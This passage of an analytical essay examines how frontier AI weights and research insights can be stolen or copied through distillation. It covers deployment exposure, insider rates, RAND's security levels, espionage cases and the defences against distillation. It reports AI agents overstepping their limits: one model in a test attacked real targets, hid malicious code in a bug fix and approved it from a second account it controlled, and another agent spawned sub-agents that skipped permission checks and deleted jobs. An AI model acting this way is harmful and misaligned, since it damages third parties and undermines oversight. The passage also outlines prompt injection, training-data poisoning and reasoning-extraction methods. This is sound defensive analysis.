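Installing the model on customers' own machines raises the risk of theft most. A bank or a defence ministry might want this because its data is not allowed to leave its network. Each such customer then holds another copy of the weights, guarded by staff the leader did not hire, and the leader may never learn of a break-in.

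| Deployment | New copies of the weights | Who gains a possible route to them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Few | The company's staff and AI agents |
| Rented access over the internet | As many as demand requires | Staff who run the extra servers |
| Hosting by a partner | At least one per partner | The partner's administrators and technicians |
| Installation at the customer | At least one per customer | The customer's staff, and anyone who breaks into its network |

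A leader can therefore deploy its model in a way that exposes the weights less and earns nearly as much. If a bank agrees to use the model over an encrypted connection, for example, the leader earns much of the revenue it would get from installing the model on the bank's premises.

### Whether the hazard grows with copies

The number of separately run sites is a better measure of the risk of theft than the number of copies. Copies in the same building share guards, administrators and software, so a thief who can't reach one probably can't reach the others. Running 1,200 copies therefore does not make theft 1,200 times as likely. Even counting sites exaggerates the risk when the sites are alike.

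Let c be the hazard from weaknesses that all sites share, such as a flaw in the software that manages them or a corrupt employee with central access. Let u be the hazard that each site adds by itself, for instance through its own technicians. With k sites, the total is

h = c + k × u

If a leader's only site has a hazard h of 0.05, with 0.04 from shared weaknesses and 0.01 from local ones, adding a second identical site raises h to 0.06. If the two sites shared no weaknesses, h would double to 0.10. Ten identical sites bring h to 0.14, and with a catch-up time of 8 months, the exclusive period falls from 6.6 months with one site to 4.8 months. Ten unrelated sites, each with a hazard of 0.05, would bring h to 0.50 and cut the exclusive period to two months.

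The split between c and u is a guess that no published data can settle, but the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Ten different site designs give a thief ten chances to find a bad one, and losing one copy of the weights is as bad as losing all of them. A leader with one well-tested design should therefore probably repeat it, even though a company that fears outages would want its sites to differ so that one flaw cannot stop them all.

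A badly run partner can undo this. If the leader with ten good sites adds one partner with a hazard of 0.15, which is more than the combined hazard of the ten sites, the exclusive period drops from 4.8 months to 3.1. Adding the hazards may understate the partner's share of the risk, because a thief with a single team will concentrate on the weakest site it can find.

American developers need so much computing power that they can't easily stay with one host. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post on the company's finances, lists agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, 5 more from Google and the chip company Broadcom, and chips in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2. The list does not show which of these places will hold finished weights. But the agreements involve at least three sets of administrators working with different equipment, so Anthropic's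 situation is closer to having unrelated sites than ten copies of one design. This is consistent with Anthropic's own concern about providers of uneven security.

In *AI 2027*, Dean expected China to reach the highest level of weight security a few months before America, partly because China would have gathered its AI work in one development zone while American data centres remained scattered.

The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weight security is at most as good as that of its computing providers. It argues that Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), promise to withstand corporate spies at the companies that host the weights, and that Anthropic probably could not do so. Confidential computing weakens the argument but does not refute it, because the host's technicians have physical access to the chips.

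Partners can also make honest mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Nobody stole weights, but the models could reach the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured.

### Counting compromised people

Dean made the most explicit public estimate of how many insiders work for a rival. He assumed that about 0.5% of the staff with privileged access at a leading American AI company are compromised, meaning they leak information to the rival as spies or under coercion. If each person is compromised independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people is compromised is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The last column matters for companies that require two people to approve a copy.

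| People with access | Expected number compromised | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 96% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4% |

In the forecast, the leading American company has about 2,000 staff with privileged access through 2026. That number falls to 200 in 2027 as AI takes over research and the government tightens security, and to about 100 by the end of that year. The share who are compromised peaks at 1% in 2026, which would be about 20 people. One spy keeps access after the cut to 200 but loses it in the cut to 100.

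The 0.5% comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Dean describes the figure as roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the project's thousand most important employees, which implies about five people. With so small a count, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.16% and 1.2%. Over that range, the chance that at least one of 100 people is compromised runs from 15% to 69%. The count also leaves out spies nobody caught. A secret wartime laboratory and a software company in San Francisco differ in so many ways that the company's true rate could easily lie outside even this range.

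The rate also applies to people who can see research secrets, few of whom may be able to copy a model. Dean defines privileged access as access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of information from the past 30 days. A person with this access already has the information to leak, but to steal the weights they would still have to reach the machines that hold them, find or deceive a second approver, and get terabytes past an egress limit without setting off an alarm.

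One way to connect the two is to assume each compromised person has a small chance, say 3%, of getting the weights out each month. Five compromised people then contribute 0.15 to h, the same as the insider share in the earlier example. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 reduces the expected contribution to 0.015. If the leader's other theft routes add up to 0.05, this cut lengthens the exclusive period from about four months to more than six. If they add up to 0.35, the period rises only from two months to 2.6, because hackers would probably get the weights anyway.

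When many people have access, the insider hazard is a better guide than the chance of having any spy at all, which hardly changes as the number of people falls. Halving access from 1,000 people to 500 halves the insider hazard but lowers the chance of having any spy only from 99% to 92%.

Cutting the number of people with access may raise the rate for each person, because a foreign agency that once had 1,000 people to approach will put the same effort into the remaining 100. Dean allows for this by holding the rate roughly constant in 2027, assuming that heavier recruitment and stricter controls cancel out.

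Wide deployment counteracts any such cut. If each data centre has 30 technicians with physical access, and each technician has the same 0.5% chance of being compromised, one data centre has a 14% chance of employing at least one compromised technician and ten have a 78% chance. Spies may find technicians less useful than senior researchers, but many technicians work for partners, and the leader has no say in whom its partners hire.

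### Why research insights are harder to guard

Limiting copies and approvals does much less for algorithmic insights, which exist wherever researchers talk, write and remember. In July 2026 RAND published a study of how to protect them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consulted 20 experts and adapted RAND's earlier work on weights. They kept its nine categories of attack and expanded the list of attack routes to 44. Six of these are new:

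- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- learning them from former employees
- planting training data that makes a model collect secrets for later theft

All but the last of these methods are poorly suited to stealing a file of several terabytes, but they work on insights because many insights are short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone could have given away that mechanism in an overheard phone call. An end-to-end training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal but can be worth less than a small idea.

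Four properties determine how exposed an insight is. Small insights leak more easily than large ones, and more people can reveal an insight that many engineers need for their work. Where the insight is kept also matters, because a design document, a slide and a researcher's memory need different protection. Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from how the finished model behaves, and office security cannot prevent that.

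The experts worried most about human spying and careless talk at events such as conference presentations and social gatherings. They rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. Dean had similarly guessed in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough.

RAND proposes five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. At each level, a company should first meet the corresponding weight level and then add further measures. The lowest two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme and divided networks. RAND thinks developers could start on it now. The highest two require isolated facilities with shielding against stray emissions, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers'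 travel and communication.

The scheme depends on compartmentalisation, which means that each person knows only the part of the work they need. This limits the damage one leak can do, but it also slows research, because ideas often come from seeing what another team is doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply over insights than over weights. A company can restrict access to its weights without changing how most people work, but it can't restrict conversation without doing so. The researchers allow that a developer might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

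The study relies on the judgement of a small group, and its attack ratings measure how feasible a route is, not how often anyone uses it. It also does not estimate how much a given theft would harm the leader, though one of its background figures gives a rough idea. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that pace still held, a rival that learned everything behind an eight-month lead could match the leader with about half the computing power it would otherwise need.

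A leader that rushes to give thousands of its staff access to its model may therefore lose months of T even if it keeps the weights safe.

### What has happened at AI companies

The public cases fit RAND's ranking better than the image of a thief walking off with a disk. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Security footage had shown the engineer near the room about half a dozen times that month, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the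 television.

OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint gives no reason why he wanted the recordings. Prosecutors have since pointed to a possible state connection, citing his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). A judge first held him without bail as a flight risk, but by 25 November he was free on bond, and his lawyer told reporters that he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

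No court has decided whether any of this is true. If it is, someone who already worked inside one of the best-funded AI companies targeted conversations, which neither an egress limit nor two-person approval protects. The company says it found the device within days of its installation, whereas skilled network intrusions often last for years. But a recorder behind a television is easier to find than a spy who remembers what colleagues tell him.

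In 2023 an outside hacker with no known ties to a government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models, according to AI Frontiers. The contractors who obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were insiders, though they worked for Anthropic's suppliers. They were among the roughly 50,000 people who, according to ai.rud.is, supplied human feedback through such vendors. Only the vendors had vetted them.

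Earlier cases outside AI show that foreign governments recruit in technology companies. The U.S. Department of Justice accused two former Twitter employees of passing users' private information to Saudi Arabia (*Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*). Spying allegations in November 2026 also involved Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, but these are unproven and concern a supplier.

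This record contains no proven case of an insider taking frontier weights for a state. It is too thin to confirm or refute that 0.5% of staff are compromised. At a company of a thousand, that would be five people, who could all be leaking insights, and the public would probably hear of one at most.

AI companies are acting as though the danger is real. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security, and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its staff for risks. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the superintelligence team's building. Anthropic also wrote in its stock-market filing that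 people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that it expected more to do so.

Intelligence veterans know how spy agencies recruit, and they may catch some of these applicants. They can do less about an honest employee whom a foreign government later pressures by threatening relatives back home. A company needs warnings from its own government about such threats, and it does not always get them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, while some executives complain that the exchange is often one-sided.

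### AI agents as insiders

Many of a developer's newest insiders are AI agents. They read the company's code, start training jobs and in some cases have wider permissions than the person who launched them. An agent can leak because a thief planted instructions in something it read, because it was trained on poisoned data, or because it pursues its task recklessly.

The risk from AI agents can't be calculated the same way as the risk from employees, because employees have different weaknesses, while a thousand agents may be copies of the same model. If there is a 0.5% chance that some hidden instruction would make that model act against its owner, the chance is still about 0.5% with a thousand agents. But a thief who has such an instruction can use it on all of them, so having one agent approve another's request adds very little protection. More agents also read more emails, web pages and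 bug reports, which gives the thief more places to plant the instruction.

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their usual safeguards and giving them internet access. ai.rud.is reports that a model acted against real targets in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, in July 2026, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and approved the change from a second account it controlled. A company whose approval process counts two accounts as two people would have the same weakness.

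Permissions can also spread unintentionally. Anthropic disclosed that an employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to launch other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake and has since introduced controls that would very likely have blocked it. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone, and an agent that copied a file would not have left that sign.

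Agents are a particular problem for compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to a member of another team who asks a good question. A leader that divides its researchers into compartments can undo that separation by giving them all such an assistant.

None of these incidents involved the theft of weights, but they suggest that internal deployment is safer when agents have narrow permissions that expire and a person has to approve anything that touches the weights. These limits take away some of the speed that made internal deployment attractive. Using agents also has a security benefit in Dean's forecast, where the reduction from 2,000 people with access to secrets to 200 depends on agents doing most of the research.

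### Whether deployment pays for its own security

Companies can reasonably reply that wide deployment earns the money that pays for security. A developer with no customers could not afford a large security team or well-built data centres, and it would soon stop being the leader. This argument is largely right for a small company, but it is weaker for one that can raise tens of billions of dollars, because such a company is mainly short of time and skilled people.

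New sites also raise the hazard on the day they open, but revenue takes months to turn into better security, so money earned from one model mostly protects the next. A leader with a catch-up time of 8 months that doubles its hazard from 0.05 to 0.10 by deploying widely loses about 33 days of exclusive use. If the revenue pays for enough security to bring the hazard back to 0.05 after six months, the leader recovers only a day and a half. If it could do so after one month, it would recover about 24 days.

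A company also might not spend the money on security. An AI Frontiers article argues that companies have too little market incentive to do so, because strict measures slow their own research and some of the benefits, such as repairs to shared open-source software, go to competitors. It also argues that the highest level of protection is too expensive for any single company, so a developer could not reach it on revenue alone.

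A leader can instead sell an older model everywhere, through every partner that wants it, and keep its newest model at a few sites with a short list of people until the defences are ready. If someone steals the older model, the leader loses much less. In exchange, the leader gives up the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, which may be large when a competitor is only three months behind and has released its own.

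## Copying a model through its public interface

A rival can copy a model without its weights by buying the model's answers and training on them, which is called distillation. Distillation shortens the catch-up time T no matter how well the leader guards its servers, and it matters most when the leader's weights are fairly safe.

### How a rival trains on the answers

The rival starts with its own model, the student, already trained on trillions of tokens of general text. The rival chooses a skill the student lacks, such as repairing large programs, and writes thousands of tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the leader's model, the teacher, through accounts that hide who is asking, and saves the replies. Some replies will be wrong, so the rival filters them. It can run code against tests and have a model grade everything else.

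The simplest way to use the remaining answers is supervised fine-tuning. The student sees a task x and tries to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. For an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave a 20% chance adds 1.6 to L, and one to which it gave 80% adds 0.2. Over millions of answers, the student comes to write much as the teacher would.

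Imitation can at best produce a perfect copy of the teacher, but reinforcement learning can produce a student that surpasses it. The student attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The rival then needs good tasks and a reliable grader more than sample answers, and it can get both from the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose.

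Some abilities transfer better than others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that distillation significantly improves coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and agentic work (long tasks in which a model uses tools). These gains took fewer request-and-reply exchanges than rivals have collected. They also spread to other subjects, so a distilled model can become more useful for hacking or biology even if the answers it was trained on hardly mention either. Anthropic gives no figures for any of these findings.

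Factual knowledge is slower to copy because each answer contains only a few facts. The student model does not acquire the leader's safeguards, such as its classifiers, because it is trained only on the text that the leader's model produces.

Distillation can't replace a rival's own training because it yields too little text. In the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges. If each were 1,000 tokens long, they would total about 150 billion tokens. The first stage of training a large model typically takes ten trillion or more, so the exchanges would supply at most about 1.5% of that. The rival still has to build a strong base model before the answers are much use to it.

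Those 150 billion tokens would take up about 600 gigabytes and would leave the leader's servers as ordinary replies to customers. An egress limit loose enough for a mass-market product would let them through. The check for hidden data would not flag them either, because every answer would be genuine output from the teacher model.

### Why hidden reasoning matters

The best models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning behind a one-page proof may run to many pages of attempts, checks and abandoned ideas. A student model trained only on finished proofs learns what a proof looks like. With the reasoning included in its training, it can also learn how to search for a proof, when to drop an approach and how to catch its own mistakes. Developers therefore hide the reasoning or show customers only a summary.

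Rivals work hard to extract a model's hidden reasoning. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This yields a plausible reconstruction, but later methods recovered the original reasoning. Anthropic reports that one company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on those that worked. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to use a new session to recover reasoning that Claude had hidden in an earlier one.

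In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at the security company Xint had found a related flaw in OpenAI's compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning traces between models, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival model. The finding doesn't show that a rival has used the flaw, but hidden reasoning evidently needs constant repair, like any other security measure.

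### What Anthropic and the agencies found

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September counts were far higher.

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
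| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and many of the exchanges were not ordinary training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in ten days, and presented the replies as its own model's work. It saved at least some of the replies for training.

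The US government has backed the accusation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" run mostly from China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the American models each company copied. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They say the companies use a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

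The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference, made without direct evidence that the state directed them.

Some of the advisory's dates conflict. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. Later versions of V3 might explain some of the list, but no model released after R1 can have helped train the original R1. The advisory and Anthropic's counts are also not fully independent, since both include the same report of MiniMax redirecting its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

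The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited that development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)).

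### How much of rivals' progress it explains

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its new model, Kimi K3, by distilling American models that included Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Shen (2026) also reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

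Xian's dates are open to question. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, but the White House then shut it down, and officials were still debating how to release it later that month. Even with the earlier date, Moonshot had only five weeks, which is enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model but far too little to train a frontier model from scratch. Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. At that rate, a company could gather February's 16 million in less than six days.

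Xian's reply therefore counts against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but not against the narrower charge that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training. The agencies repeated that charge in September. Anthropic's own report gives it little support, because it describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models. The only distillation case involving Fable that the report mentions is an attempt by Z.ai.

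The strongest circumstantial evidence of distillation comes from Z.ai's GLM-5.3. All of its gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training, which is where distilled answers would help. GLM-5.3 did especially well at hacking, and Anthropic reports that Z.ai ran a campaign to copy American models' hacking skills before the release. But Z.ai may have achieved much of this with its own reinforcement learning, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from distillation.

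A rough comparison suggests that copying does not explain most of the progress, and that what a company does with the answers it copies matters more than how many it has. Anthropic counted about 44 times as many exchanges from Alibaba as from Z.ai, yet in October Z.ai had the best open-weight model for hacking. The counts cover different periods and leave out what each company took from OpenAI and Google.

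Researchers could settle how much distillation helps by training two copies of one base model, the first on a teacher's answers and the second on the best data they could produce without a teacher. They would then measure how much extra computing power the second needed to catch up. An American developer could do this with an open-weight model. Anthropic's internal research may have come close to such an experiment, but neither the company nor the agencies have published how many months distillation saves.

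Without such a figure, the size of the gap is only indirect evidence. Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones in early December 2026. In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put America's lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The estimates measure different things, since Raschka's covers only released models. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of a student model trained on tasks like the ones they contain.

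A three-month gap is short, but it is still longer than the few weeks a rival needs to collect answers and fine-tune on them, so something else must be holding rivals back. A shortage of computing power is a likely cause. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so a shortage slows both copying and original work. This argument supports the limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic has long favored, but Anthropic is probably right that a rival short of chips cannot make up for them with bought answers alone.

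Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. That seems about right. The agencies claim more than they have shown when they use the word "core". Distillation probably does more to explain how quickly rivals match each new American release than how they came to have strong models in the first place.

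A rival that distils a leader's model can use the resulting model, if it is good enough, to help with its own research. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A leader that loses two months of its lead to distillation may lose more later if the rival spends those months doing research with a better model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day the advisory came out that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". This would be true of a rival that only imitated, but not necessarily of one that also used the distilled model for research.

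### Holding the newest model back

A leader can slow distillation by restricting access to its best model, so that rivals cannot buy answers to train on. Suppose, as before, that a rival would need eight months to catch up through its own research but only six if it could buy answers from the first day. A leader with a theft hazard of 0.05 that used the model only internally for two months before selling it would extend its exclusive period from 5.2 months to 6.6. Waiting longer would add nothing, because the rival would by then catch up without the answers. For a leader with a hazard of 0.5, the same two-month wait would extend the exclusive period by only two days.

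Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, and models with similar hacking ability had arrived by late September. It put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed it was on par with Fable 5 (Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*). Taken at face value, the dates and Moonshot's claim imply that rivals needed nearly six months to match the restricted model and about five weeks to match the one on general sale.

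This comparison is weak evidence. The first figure is about hacking, while the second rests on Moonshot's claim about its model as a whole. Because Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Mythos Preview, one could just as well count from April, and K3 would then have taken a little over three months. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at hacking, so rivals would probably have needed longer to match it even if it had been released. From June they could also learn from Fable 5, so nobody has observed how long they would take to match a model of this class that stayed restricted.

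The rivals' actions are more informative than how long they took. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, while seven Chinese companies targeted the models it sells to everyone. Z.ai first tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, but Fable's safeguards kept spoiling the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

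Restrictions and safeguards kept Z.ai from the skills it wanted most, but it found another model in the industry to learn from. A leader gains little by holding back its model if a competitor sells one that is nearly as good. When several American companies are within a few months of each other, withholding a model can push copiers to a slightly older or weaker one, which delays them by roughly the time separating the two models.

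In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause was meant to stop customers from using the models for harm, and any protection against copying is a by-product. It would also be a poor test of whether withholding models hinders copying, since rivals can still learn from Anthropic's older models and from other companies' new ones.

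### Defences that honest customers also feel

A leader that does sell its model can try to keep distillers out, but the law gives it little help. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies lobby governments instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation (Caixin Global, *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). The experts who defended Moonshot in July pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. American companies also disagree with each other about distillation. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter that month defending it as an essential technique and asking for narrow remedies against unlawful extraction. Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plans would frighten Chinese developers.

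Rate limits are the most obvious technical defence. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent around 850 requests a day from each of more than 3,500 accounts. A limit of 200 a day per account would have forced it to find about 15,000 accounts, but a single reseller network has run more than 20,000 at once. Moonshot's forwarded requests came to fewer than six a day per account. A programmer's AI agents can make hundreds in an afternoon, so no limit that paying customers would accept could have stopped Moonshot.

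Identity checks make each new account more expensive for a rival. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Honest customers lose some privacy and time, and a few will have trouble proving who they are. The checks miss resellers that use keys stolen from legitimate companies. They also don't stop a rival from buying records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, as SenseTime did.

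Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful for training a copy. Claude now summarises its reasoning. Attackers used to make it reveal that reasoning by changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before it, but since Fable 5.1 new accounts on the programming interface can't change these. The measures also hinder customers who want to see why a model reached a conclusion, and developers whose software needs to edit a conversation midway.

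The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them, since a warning would let them switch to another account. According to SecureWorld, the changes could include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or another style. Distillers already run quality tests to detect such countermeasures, so the changes would have to spoil the training without being noticed.

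Mistakes would be common even with a good detector, because distillers are rare among customers. Suppose 20,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. The detector would flag 19,000 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers. Under the agencies' proposal, those honest customers would pay for worse answers and have no way to find out. If the developer instead asked flagged customers to verify their identity, it would warn the distillers, but most honest customers could clear themselves in a few minutes.

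## What a theft gives rivals and how they respond

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model as it was on that day. The leader keeps improving its own model, so the copy loses value every month unless the thief can improve it too. To get a newer version, the thief has to break in again, whereas a rival that relies on distillation can buy answers from each new release. The damage from a theft therefore depends on how soon the leader replaces the stolen model and on what the thief can do with it in the meantime.

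### How stolen weights age

Suppose the leader finishes a better model every M months, and a thief needs a fresh break-in to get each one. With a constant hazard h, the share of the time in which only the leader has the newest model is

(1 − e^(−hM)) / (hM)

This share depends only on the product of the hazard h and the time between models M, so finishing models twice as often protects it as much as halving the hazard does. Faster research therefore helps protect the share because stolen weights go stale sooner, while wider deployment puts it at risk because the weights become easier to steal.

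| Leader's choice | Share of time alone with the newest model, h = 0.05 | Same, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A new model every four months | 91% | 43% |
| Rush research: a new model every two months | 95% | 63% |
| Rush deployment: the hazard doubles | 82% | 25% |
| Rush both | 91% | 43% |

A leader that rushes both research and releases ends up with the same share as before, though its models improve twice as fast. Rushing research helps only if the research actually speeds up. If the leader releases the same progress in smaller steps, its next model overtakes a stolen one sooner, but by a smaller margin.

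Moving faster also doesn't protect the leader from an intruder who stays inside its network and copies each new model as it appears. If the leader speeds up research by giving thousands more staff and agents access to the weights, it rushes internal deployment as well.

An egress limit is particularly effective when the leader's research is fast. If copying the weights takes three months and the leader replaces its model after four, a thief who starts on the first day has the newest model for one month. If the leader replaces it after two months, the copy is out of date before it is complete.

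### What the thief needs besides the file

Some uses of a stolen model take very few chips. An intelligence agency that wants to find flaws in one adversary's software can run a handful of copies for weeks. Running thousands of copies as AI researchers takes a large cluster, so a thief with few chips gets much less from that use. An episode of ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, about a possible Chinese model of Claude Mythos's class, discusses whether the ratio of computing power between the United States and China may matter more than the gap in capability.

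In Gan's model of AI pauses, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times the chips make research twice as fast. Suppose the leader needs four months to build a successor to the stolen model. A thief with equally good researchers and a quarter of the chips would need eight months, and one with a hundredth of the chips would need 40. The stolen model would still be very useful to the second thief, but the leader would have replaced its own model ten times by the time that thief built a successor.

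To improve a stolen model, a thief also needs training data, software and the know-how behind the model, most of which is not in the weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI models can increasingly supply some of the expertise needed to steal and host other models, so lack of skill may hold thieves back less in future.

They also question whether a small lead is worth much in a contest between states. AI might let one country dominate another only if the first is many steps ahead, for example at level 30 when its rival is at level 15. If so, a rival can prevent this with occasional thefts that keep it within a few steps, even if the leader is the only one with its best model most of the time. For a company selling its model, though, a lead of two months may be enough to win customers.

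### Why *AI 2027* has only one theft

In *AI 2027*, China steals the model Agent-2 from the fictional American company OpenBrain, but does not steal its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. The scenario's writers considered a second theft very plausible and have called the decision a toss-up. They left it out for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China is also only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the extra effort.

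As a quick fix, OpenBrain limits egress by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so that copying Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. A rival three months behind would have matched Agent-3 by then. This suggests that hardening could aim to make copying take longer than the rival needs to catch up, a more modest target than perfect security. The target is much harder to meet when the lead is long. With T at eight months, a thief who spends three months copying still gets the model five months early.

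The reasoning also depends on OpenBrain finding out about the first theft. A victim unaware of the theft has no reason to close its connections, so the thief can get in the same way again. RAND's experience of state intrusions suggests that discovery may take much longer than the month Dean allows.

The egress limit would also weaken if developers got more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning and less from size, because smaller files take less time to copy. A thief inside the network might instead train a smaller model on the stolen one's outputs and take that out. The scenario has only three main models before OpenBrain reaches very high security in December 2027, so a second theft would give China two of the three.

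### A rival that learns from the leader
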